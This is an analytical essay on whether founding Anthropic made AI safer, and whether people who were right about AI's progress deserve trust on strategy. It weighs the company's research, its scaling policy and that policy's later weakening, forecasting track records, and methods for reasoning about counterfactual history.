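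In *Anthropic*, a set of notes, Matuschak found the 2023 document unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and staff, or explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The siblings had discussed other labs in the podcast, but mostly expressed a hope, saying that Anthropic should set a good example and encourage others to do the same.

### Research on large models

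Amodei argued for large models on the grounds that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In the podcast he described a model with five billion parameters that always failed to add three-digit numbers, and one with a hundred billion that succeeded 70% or 80% of the time, although the models' general skill at predicting text had improved smoothly. If dangerous behaviour appears in the same way, nobody can study it in a small model. Anthropic added that researchers need to train and inspect the models themselves, which they cannot do as customers who only send questions to someone else's model.

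Some of the company's research fits this well. In May 2024 it announced that its researchers had found millions of "features" inside a version of Claude, its main model. Features are combinations of artificial neurons that represent particular concepts, and the researchers could change Claude's behaviour by switching them on and off. But Anthropic reported, when it raised a further $580 million, that its early successes in this field came from small language models, and Amodei said in 2022 that universities could do part of the work. Outsiders can now do more of it because Meta and other companies have since published the weights of large models, which the founders could not have counted on in 2021.

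It is harder to say whether the research has made AI safer. Amodei wanted several methods that fail in different cases. Suppose a model would produce 1,000 harmful answers, and each of two methods catches 90% of them. If both methods miss the same answers, 100 get through, but if their failures are unrelated, only about 10 do. A judge can't learn which case is closer to the truth by counting Anthropic's papers.

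Critics doubt there has been much progress on the hard part of the problem, keeping control of systems that act by themselves. They also argue that any company would have trained its chatbot to be polite and to refuse dangerous requests, because customers and regulators demand it. The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic did research that needed large models, but it doesn't show how much the research reduced risk.

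### Near the frontier, then at it

In 2022 Amodei said that Anthropic should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art" but should not race ahead, build models far bigger than other companies', or stir up excitement about them. In April 2023 reporters obtained an investor pitch in which the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable system the public could use.

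Forum writers still argue about whether this broke a promise. Some say Anthropic's leaders had told early investors and staff that they would release only second-best models. Others who were closely involved say they had never heard this before Claude 3. Taken literally, Amodei's words in 2022 ruled out far bigger models but not slightly better ones. But he presented restraint as part of the plan, and that part has the worst record, because by 2024 Anthropic was competing to lead.

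Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, it takes in as much as its entire first funding round about every 17 hours. The founders needed income to stay near the frontier, so they have succeeded on their own terms, but the company would now lose more revenue by showing restraint. According to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Amodei acknowledged in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

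### The model held back in 2022

Anthropic's supporters often cite its decision, made before ChatGPT came out, to delay releasing Claude. In the *Core views*, the company said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Perrigo places the decision in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release, and says Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. Amodei told the story again on an investor's podcast in February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

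These accounts agree on the main point, but they all come from Anthropic and date from after ChatGPT's success. Without a record from 2022, outsiders can't check how much the fear of a race mattered at the time.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in late August probably delayed the race by three months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT roughly three months later. One forum writer suggested that the delay was even shorter, because OpenAI staff may have heard about Claude and hurried ChatGPT out, but gave this theory only about a 30% chance.

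Calling the decision foolish just because a race began anyway would be outcome bias. Amodei couldn't have known that OpenAI was three months away. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

The decision is also evidence about what sort of company Anthropic was. If a company that puts safety first had a 60% chance of holding the model back, and an ordinary start-up had a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of the safety-first company. But Anthropic had about 50 staff and, by Amodei's account, had started without any idea of how it would make money, so an ordinary start-up in that position might well have hesitated too. If an ordinary start-up's chance of holding back was 40%, the ratio drops to 1.5 to 1.

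### The policy that others copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development if the protections weren't ready in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

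This is the best evidence for the founders' bet. Even critics of the policy credit Anthropic with influence. They say its staff lobbied for such policies in Washington and London in 2023, and that the British government then asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit that November.

Critics dispute whether Anthropic's influence was good. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft for particular uses before anyone can sell it, and critics think AI companies should have started with similar rules. A company that writes its own policy also decides when it has complied. In 2024 Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against disasters. It argued that best practice was too unsettled for the state to enforce standards before any harm had occurred. It mildly supported the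 bill after amendments, but the governor vetoed it. If governments would otherwise have passed stricter laws sooner, Anthropic's success in spreading its policy could count against the company.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, told Perrigo in 2024 that such policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July.

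Strait was right that the promise was fragile, but Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. That may be correct, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and its rivals were already racing. Since then, by the company's own account, the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic's defence of the new policy is therefore also an admission that the third link partly failed. Rivals copied the idea of a safety policy but did not become careful enough for Anthropic to feel safe keeping its own promise.

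The new condition is also weak. If every leading company agreed to pause only when it was well ahead, none would pause in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is strongest. An Anthropic employee who defended the change pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. If it never was, it was always weaker evidence for the founders' bet than it appeared.

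On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

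Rivals would hardly have answered an outsider so quickly, so the episode supports the claim that a leading company has influence others lack. But Altman copied the easiest of the three steps, and none of these statements obliges anyone to slow down. The critics can also argue that Amodei was asking for relief from a race his own company had intensified.

### The case that Anthropic made things worse

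A 2025 critique describes Anthropic's founders as moderate accelerationists, who sped AI up while sincerely believing that they were making it safer. Its case begins at OpenAI, where, according to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued for scaling language models as fast as possible but delaying their release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred smaller steps. He and several future co-founders also published the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power, and this showed competitors how to improve their own models.

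The critic also faults Anthropic itself. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock", because each new model would cost more to train and they would soon be unable to catch up. So the founders hurried to enter a race they considered dangerous. Anthropic later built agents that could operate a computer, worked with the defence contractor Palantir to supply American intelligence agencies, and filled most of its outside board seats with people experienced in growing technology companies. The critic agrees that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, but thinks this is too low a standard.

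The account of GPT-3 is the strongest part of the argument, but Anthropic was founded later, so it can count against the founding only indirectly, as evidence about the founders' judgment and what they might have done if they had stayed at OpenAI. The evidence about Anthropic's own effect on the speed of AI development is weaker for the years before ChatGPT, since the company had not released a chatbot, and stronger from 2024 on, when its models led the field in some respects.

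A separate argument is that a new competitor makes existing companies less willing to pay for safety, because each becomes less likely to build the system that decides the future. Suppose a safety measure would make a company's own system one percentage point less likely to cause a disaster, and the company values avoiding that disaster at $300 billion. The measure is worth $3 billion if the company builds the deciding system. With two equally strong companies, each has a 50% chance of doing so, and the measure is worth $1.5 billion beforehand. With three, it is worth only $1 billion.

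Anthropic's defenders would say that the third company cares more than the others. Suppose it values avoiding a disaster at $900 billion and would pay up to $3 billion for the measure:

| Cost of the safety measure | Chance that the winner has adopted it, with two companies | With the more careful third company |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $1.2 billion | 100% | 33% |
| $2 billion | 0% | 33% |

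The careful company makes no difference when safety requires little sacrifice and helps when it requires a lot. In between, it does harm, because its arrival leads the other two to drop a safety measure they would otherwise have taken. The example leaves out imitation, which the founders were relying on. It also exaggerates the effect of a new company in a crowded field. With five equal competitors, a sixth lowers each one's chance of winning from 20% to 17%.

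Adding a third company also makes coordination harder, because an agreement has to satisfy three pairs of rivals instead of one. Anyone who hopes to end the race altogether now has one more company to stop.

### A stronger OpenAI

Defenders of Anthropic object that this argument ignores what would have happened without the company. If the founders had not left, OpenAI would have kept the people who trained GPT-3 and might have earned much of the revenue that Anthropic now earns. Removing one competitor can make the others bigger and harder to stop. A forum writer illustrated this with two snowballs that roll down a hill and slow each other when they collide.

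They also list things that a race between only OpenAI and Google might have lacked, including close work with Britain's AI Security Institute, published tests for dangerous behaviour, stronger safeguards against using AI to make biological weapons, and a great deal of money for safety research. Each item needs its own counterfactual, because OpenAI and Google have safety teams too and the institute would have looked for other partners. The writer who compiled much of this list called their own verdict on Anthropic "Uncertain".

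Another forum writer disapproved of Anthropic when it started but now considers founding it a good choice, and has become more negative about the founding of OpenAI. They think human extinction would not become less likely if OpenAI forcibly took over Anthropic, but would if Google's parent company took over both. In their view, having fewer competitors is better only if someone trustworthy is left in charge.

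### Three baselines

The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Anthropic became a leading developer, did safety research, and wrote a policy that others imitated and that Anthropic later weakened. Whether founding the company did good depends on what the founders and everyone else would have done otherwise.

Take a judge who thinks that each month by which dangerous AI arrives earlier adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. The judge also thinks that all of Anthropic's safety research and influence together removed 2 points. Some of that work would have happened anyway, so Anthropic gets credit only for the part that would have been missing. All the numbers here are invented:

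| Without Anthropic | Dangerous AI arrives later by | Share of the safety work missing | Risk added by the speed-up | Risk removed by the safety work | Anthropic's effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders stay at OpenAI | 3 months | 50% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points lower |
| They leave frontier work | 24 months | 80% | 2.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.8 points higher |
| Another firm fills the place | 0 months | 90% | 0 points | 1.8 points | 1.8 points lower |

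If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept scaling models there, so AI progress would have been delayed only briefly without Anthropic, but they would also have done some of the same safety research. If they had left frontier work, OpenAI would have lost them and gained no new rival, so Anthropic seems to have sped up the race a lot. If an ordinary company had taken Anthropic's place, the race would have been just as fast, so nearly all of Anthropic's safety work would count as a gain. The verdict in the last column changes sign twice, even though the judge's view of what happened stays the same.

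People with firmer views don't need to choose a baseline so carefully. Under any baseline, they will conclude that Anthropic didn't help if they think the safety work achieved nothing, or that it did if they think a delay is worthless.

The choice of baseline also affects how particular events are graded. Holding Claude back earns Anthropic credit only if another firm would have had a similar model and released it, because under the other two baselines there would have been no separate Claude to release. None of the three baselines clearly includes a pledge to pause, so although dropping the pledge looks like a pure loss compared with the Anthropic of 2023, it only cancels an earlier gain unless people had relied on it. For example, an engineer might have joined because of the pledge, or a legislator might have decided that a law could wait.

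The founders could choose whether to stay at OpenAI or leave frontier work, but not whether another firm would appear. If a founder's real alternative was to leave frontier work, the fair comparison is therefore a mixture of the last two rows. With these numbers, founding Anthropic reduces risk if the chance of another firm filling its place was above 31%.

That chance looks low in 2021, when the first investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both worried about AI and might not have backed an ordinary competitor. It was much higher after ChatGPT. Amazon, which has put $8 billion into Anthropic, would probably have looked for another partner. But a replacement would have lacked the team that trained GPT-3 and might have been slower, so "0 months" is generous to Anthropic. Staying at OpenAI is also an uncertain baseline. The founders thought Altman had repeatedly steered them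 into decisions they opposed, and they might have left a year later anyway.

### Who is grading

Nearly everyone who knows enough to grade Anthropic has a stake in the result. Its staff own part of the company. Paul Christiano joined the trust that helps choose its board, and a month later published an argument for policies like the RSP. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round and also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, whose former director, Karnofsky, married Daniela Amodei. Perrigo discloses that TIME's owner runs Salesforce, another investor in Anthropic.

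The conflict of interest extends to people who have never worked at Anthropic. One defender expects the company's success to bring hundreds of billions of dollars to AI safety. If that is even roughly right, many independent researchers may come to depend on donors who got rich from the company they are judging. Rivals have the opposite interest, and Musk, who praised Amodei in September, owns one of them. Critics who have spent years campaigning against AI companies would also find it hard to change their minds. The 2025 critique says it is not a balanced analysis.

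A stake in Anthropic makes a person's opinion less informative, though not necessarily wrong. If an employee has a 95% chance of calling the founding a good decision if it was one and an 85% chance if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research on large models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and the critic of 2025 wrote that Anthropic had been more careful than OpenAI. The opinion of the forum writer who came to support Anthropic after opposing it is also more informative than a lifelong supporter's, though the writer already knew how well the company had done when they changed their mind.

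## Whether having been right about AI earns trust on strategy

The journalist Dylan Matthews also changed his mind after seeing how AI developed. In 2015 he went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He knew them for funding malaria nets and opposing cages for hens, and was surprised to find most people there talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do a great deal for poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

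Matthews remembers meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic and more or less started the study of what happens inside neural networks. He also met Amanda Askell, who now shapes Claude's character, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews doesn't think he should have adopted their views on how dangerous AI was, because they disagreed with each other about that then and still do. He thinks his mistake was dismissing the idea that AI might improve quickly and change everyone's lives.

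He blames two rules of thumb. The first was to trust mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he believed, or have less reason to try. The second was a distaste for anything that seemed like "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that outsmarted people required too many leaps of imagination.

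Matthews says he now trusts the people who were right about AI "much, much more", but the change is smaller than that sounds. When one of them predicts economic growth of 30% a year, he is extremely sceptical, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed the prediction outright. He borrows the writer Keith Gessen's example of the historian Edward Keenan, who thought the Bolshevik Revolution mattered little compared with the collectivisation of farms. People could call Keenan crazy, but nobody would call him a fool. Matthews has mainly become more willing to listen to such claims, which takes much less evidence than believing them.

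He also now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed, so it is easier for him to praise people worried about AI than it would have been in 2015.

### Four claims in one

Saying that these people were right about AI can mean four things, each of which requires different evidence: that they correctly predicted AI would matter a great deal, that working on it early was a good bet, that the work made AI less dangerous, or that they should be trusted on the next question.

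What AI systems and companies have done since 2015 has largely settled whether AI would matter. But Matthews sets a rather easy test when he credits the people he met with being open to the idea that AI "could prove hugely important", because a claim that something *could* happen is hard to refute. Their belief that AI would probably improve quite quickly was riskier, and it came true.

Whether the bet was a good one depends on how the odds looked in 2015 and what else those people could have done. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI would become powerful during their career. They expected work on AI to do 30 times as much good as work on malaria if that happened, and no good if it didn't. The expected value of working on AI was then three times that of working on malaria, and the bet would have been just as good if AI had stalled. If they had expected only five times as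 much good, the bet was worth half as much as working on malaria, and the boom since then doesn't make it wise. Matthews says the bet succeeded more than he could have imagined, but the success he describes is in gaining influence.

To show that the work reduced danger, one would need an estimate of the danger now and another of the danger without the work.

Trusting someone on the next question requires a record on similar questions and some reason to think that the same skill applies. It also requires choosing whom to trust, since people who take AI seriously disagree about its risks. Yudkowsky thinks misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who also thinks AI deserves extremely serious attention, put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. If both had given a 90% chance that AI would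 matter greatly, the likelihood ratio between them would be 1, so the AI boom would give no reason to follow one over the other. Matthews acknowledges a "vast amount of internal disagreement" and calls his new trust a blunt heuristic.

### What readers made of the essay

On a forum for effective altruists, one reader of the essay granted that the movement had foreseen AI's progress but doubted that it had made much difference. The reader argued that films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines decades earlier, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without the movement. AI companies would also have paid for research into their models' inner workings, the reader thought, because customers don't want a machine that nobody understands.

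A defender replied that researchers had used this kind of tool to find an objective that others had deliberately trained into a model. That is progress, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about who would have done the research otherwise. Another reader, who had once thought AI would amount to nothing, said that being right about its progress justified a large change of mind, whatever the movement had achieved. This reader had thought the biological-anchors forecast was ludicrously early, but it now looks too late.

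The fullest defence was a list of institutions. According to its writer, the movement had provided more and better staff for government AI safety institutes and for outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models. It had also built training programmes for new researchers and campaigned on policy, often with people who accepted lower pay. Someone objected that these were all intermediate steps between effort and safety, and that the list didn't show which of them would have existed anyway. The writer largely accepted this, but pointed out that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

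That reply is fair, but it limits what the defence can claim. An institute's staff and budget are easy to count, and they show that the movement could build institutions. They are evidence of safety only if the institute's findings changed what a developer did, and nobody in the discussion showed a case where that happened.

Another commenter defended the early interest in AI by arguing that it might end up paying for malaria nets. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the commenter put at roughly $37.8 billion at the current valuation, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy had ever given out. If even part of that money goes to global health, the interest in AI will have brought money to the cause rather than diverting it, as Matthews feared in 2015. But his critics in 2015 were not recommending AI safety as a way to get rich, so the money would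 reflect good luck rather than good judgment.

One reader thought the sceptics had missed a stronger argument, that early safety efforts started the race between AI companies sooner and sped it up. The reader had not looked into the history and called the argument only plausible. henryaj develops it in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), a reply to Matthews. He writes that people worried about AI helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. A small group of them also worked out the scaling laws, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

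In henryaj's view, the people worried about AI compare unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues not to publish. He pressed the American government to build the weapon only when Germany seemed to be working on one. By contrast, henryaj thinks the people worried about AI skipped the first step of keeping quiet, even though it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions on training language models.

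He admits all this might have happened anyway. But if he is right, having judged AI's importance correctly is a reason to trust someone less on strategy, because the people who first see what a technology can do are also well placed to build it.

### The bold calls that nobody remembers

SAS's *The Forecasting Savant* (2014) describes a stranger who emails a correct prediction of an election upset, then of a boxing match, then of four more events, and promises a stock tip next. A sender could easily fake such a run by writing to 6,400 people, telling half of them that one side will win and the other half the opposite, and writing again only to those who received the correct prediction. After six rounds, 100 people would have seen a perfect record from a sender who needed no forecasting skill.

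The same thing can happen without cheating, because people remember the bold predictions that came true and forget the others. Suppose that in 2015 a hundred groups each announced that some new technology would remake the world. Ten had real foresight and a 40% chance of being right, while the other ninety had a 5% chance. On average, 4 of the ten and 4.5 of the ninety turn out to be right. Success is still good evidence, since it raises the chance that a group had foresight from 10% to 47%. But someone who has never heard of the groups that were wrong will probably think the chance is much higher.

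In 2022, Dan Luu reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls finding the predictions generally wrong in both their results and their reasoning. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technology enthusiasts whose speculation about the future went badly wrong. Some of the first people to worry about AI came from the Extropians' mailing list, so the people now celebrated for being right about AI overlap with those whose failed speculation has been forgotten.

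Correcting for this requires scoring everyone. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues discuss a 2012 study that did so for stock-market pundits, ranking 68 of them on 6,582 forecasts. The pundits averaged about 97 forecasts each, but some had made only a handful, and the ranking gave short records the same weight as long ones. Long-range claims about AI are far fewer and vaguer, and most people who make them would have only a handful to score.

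Sceptics sometimes take this reasoning further. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that people in every age have believed they were living on the edge of a great rupture, all wrongly, and all thinking themselves cleverer than their predecessors. This is a good reason to start with a low probability of such a rupture. The record of failures is weaker evidence against predictions of human extinction, though, because nobody would be left to record a success. The argument also applies to the claim that AI will end or transform human history, not to the more modest claim that AI would matter a great deal, which Matthews's sources got right.

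Selection bias affects Matthews less than someone who first heard of these people in 2026, because he met them and disagreed with them in print before anyone knew the outcome. But he writes that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the conference. The three he describes at length all became prominent, and two of them were not yet working full-time on AI safety. He would be much more likely to forget an attendee who spent the next decade on an approach that failed.

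### Yudkowsky's record

People who worry about AI were already arguing about their own track records in 2022. That year, in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forum user called Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a real record requires preregistration, clear resolution criteria, stated probabilities, and enough forecasts to rule out luck.

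Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for slowly and predictably moving towards conclusions he had reached years before, but he had not entered forecasts there himself. He had said elsewhere that he thought naming particular years was harmful, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know how good his intuitions were without testing them. Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet with Christiano meets the first three conditions, but it is a single forecast.

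A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but thought it focused too much on one man, since hardly anyone in the field had a proper record. The same would apply to most of the people Matthews now trusts, so his best evidence is the dated forecasts he cites. He reports that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were very accurate in late 2024 about what AI would do in 2025, and that their main error was underestimating how much AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. These forecasts are a good reason to consult such people about the next year or two, but a weaker reason to rely on them about the next twenty, as Cotra's own 2020 forecast showed.

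Garfinkel looked for failed predictions instead in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010. In 2001 he apparently thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel saw a habit of making dramatic and overconfident predictions, and advised readers to give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI for a long time.

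Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and thought this fair, because Yudkowsky so often drew attention to his own successes. But a list of someone's failures is as biased as a list of their successes, and combining the two doesn't measure their overall record. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He stood by the one about nanotechnology. Some readers had compared it to a silly school essay, but Yudkowsky had founded an institute and spent years acting on what he believed.

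Richard Ngo replied that for anyone who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made a big claim. In his view, one defers to a thinker mainly to learn which ideas to take seriously, and can correct for overconfidence afterwards. He gave the example of an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields

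0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

That makes the organisation about twice as valuable as it would be if one ignored him, and Ngo thought a factor of two seldom changes grant decisions in such an uncertain field.

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that the gaps are often much larger than that. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic that could end humanity matters only in the 1 in 10,000 cases where AI doesn't. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. So believing Yudkowsky lowers the estimated value of that work by a factor of about 5,000.

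Ngo's argument is a good case for reading Yudkowsky and for the openness that Matthews recommends. Shah's argument is more relevant to strategy, because funders still have to decide how to divide their money after they have listened.

### Whether safety researchers underestimated their own power

A good forecast can also make people trust a strategy that doesn't follow from it. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes a case in *What just happened?* (2026). Christiano argued that developers might reach AGI without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence, and that takeoff would be gradual. Ngo thinks events have supported both claims. But Christiano was working at OpenAI, and people took his success as evidence that OpenAI's research plans and overall strategy were sound. As Ngo understands it, Christiano privately opposed one part of that strategy, scaling up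 language models for the sake of safety research. He did not criticise the company in public.

Ngo's larger complaint is that people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend, planned to make AI safer faster than they made it more capable, but did the reverse. His main evidence is ChatGPT, which grew out of projects that safety-minded researchers had joined or led. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of an early RLHF model to those of a model more than 100 times larger, which on his reading had only the simpler training. This suggests that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't show how soon someone else would have used it.

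Safety researchers often defended such work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo replies that this other person would usually have been another safety researcher making the same argument. Suppose three labs full of such people can each build a chatbot. If one holds back, the chatbot arrives two months later, and if all three do, it arrives three years later. Each lab is right that holding back alone would delay the chatbot by only two months, but their three estimates add up to six months, far less than the three years they could have gained together. Ngo thinks the alignment community underestimated its own power in this way.

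The example works only if no outside company was close behind and the three labs could have agreed. One critic of Ngo's series doubted that they could, arguing that if winning an argument inside a lab takes half the staff and only 5% share the worry, those 5% had little power, so they could not have underestimated it by much. Another reader suggested that there may have been no mistake. Making weak AI systems more capable may just have been easier than making them safe, and anyone who drew attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to race for it. On that view, Ngo would have to name an option that was available at the time and would have gone better.

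Another reader thought Ngo had not criticized Yudkowsky's institute enough, since it had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team. The reader took this as a sign that people are bad at strategy in general. Ngo replied that the institute's plan started with basic theory and so did little damage when it failed.

Ngo argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, and neither can a community that doesn't hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. His argument works whether the world is better or worse off, but it still requires a counterfactual judgment, because saying that these people sped AI up means claiming that it would have moved more slowly without them.

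He also gives a reason to discount the community's past agreement about its strategy. When he reread an old post on the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. If others did the same, an outsider who counted opinions in those years would have overestimated the community's support for working with the companies.

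## Methods for estimating what would have happened otherwise

Ngo's complaint that safety researchers sped up AI depends on a comparison with a world that never existed, and so does every verdict on the founding of OpenAI or Anthropic. Many historians have refused to make such comparisons. According to Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), E. H. Carr called them parlour games because a historian can pick any turning point, imagine anything after it, and reach whichever conclusion suits him.

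Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that nobody who talks about causes can avoid counterfactuals. Suppose a researcher thinks one thing caused a war. Statisticians calculate "degrees of freedom" as the number of cases minus the number of possible causes, minus one. One war and one cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is too few to support any causal claim. The researcher has to add cases, either other real wars or an imagined version of this one. Heninger used real cases when he searched other technologies for overhangs. For a one-off decision, people mostly have to imagine the alternative, and political scientists have worked out some rules for doing so.

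### Rules for rewriting history

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 2020; first published 1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Levy later revised and extended the criteria.

The best-known rule is to change as little of history as possible. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 could easily have failed, so a historian can imagine his survival without changing anything else in Europe. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 requires many more changes, because whatever made it democratic would have affected much else. Levy adds that the likelier the change looked beforehand, the better. An option that leaders nearly chose makes a good starting point, but one they dismissed as too demanding does not, because they would have needed different reasons or resources to choose it.

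The facts that an argument relies on must also be able to hold once the imagined change has happened, a requirement the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "cotenability". The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railroads, assuming that other technologies, including the car, would have developed in their place. Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads.

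Fearon gives a subtler case. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders' faith in attacking first was an important cause of the First World War, and that they would have been in less of a hurry to mobilise had they understood how strong the defence was. Scott Sagan replied that countries with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, which might have made smaller wars more likely. Fearon considers this the right kind of objection because a critic has to say what else would have changed along with the leaders' beliefs and how that would have affected the outcome. It isn't enough to say that the leaders could never have thought differently.

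Finally, the reasoning that links the change to its result has to hold in real cases. If a historian says that leaders hold back when they expect a long war, we should be able to find real leaders who did. No real case can contradict a principle invented for a single imagined one, so such a principle doesn't support the historian's conclusion.

Levy adds three cautions. Predictions get worse with every further step from the change. Somebody has to argue for a rival counterfactual, because one that looks convincing alone may look weak beside another. And events can return to their old course after the change. An attack on the American base at Pleiku is often given as a cause of escalation in Vietnam, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that Pleikus were like streetcars, and another would have come along shortly. Similarly, Frank Harvey examined the views of Gore, his likely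 advisers and the intelligence agencies, and concluded that a President Gore would probably have invaded Iraq, contrary to what many people assume. Other scholars disagree, but they now need evidence about Gore to support their case.

### Language models without OpenAI

The claim that language models would have arrived later without OpenAI is too vague to assess, as the conflicting forum guesses showed. The outcome used here is therefore the publication of a language model as capable as GPT-3, which actually happened in May 2020.

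The supposed change to history also needs to be definite. A small one would be that DeepMind's planned counteroffers to OpenAI's first staff succeeded. Only a handful of people would have needed to decide differently in one week, and OpenAI's founders evidently thought they might, since they raised pay at once.

But the whole team would then have been working for Google, which weakens the usual argument for a long delay. That argument relies on Google's doubts about scaling in 2020, when Ilya Sutskever, who did believe in it, had been at OpenAI for more than four years. If he and his colleagues had been at Google instead, the company would have had both the money and the people who believed in scaling. They might have persuaded their managers and reached GPT-3 at about the time OpenAI did, or their managers might have refused for years. So we can't assume that Google would still have been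 as sceptical in 2020 if OpenAI were removed in this way.

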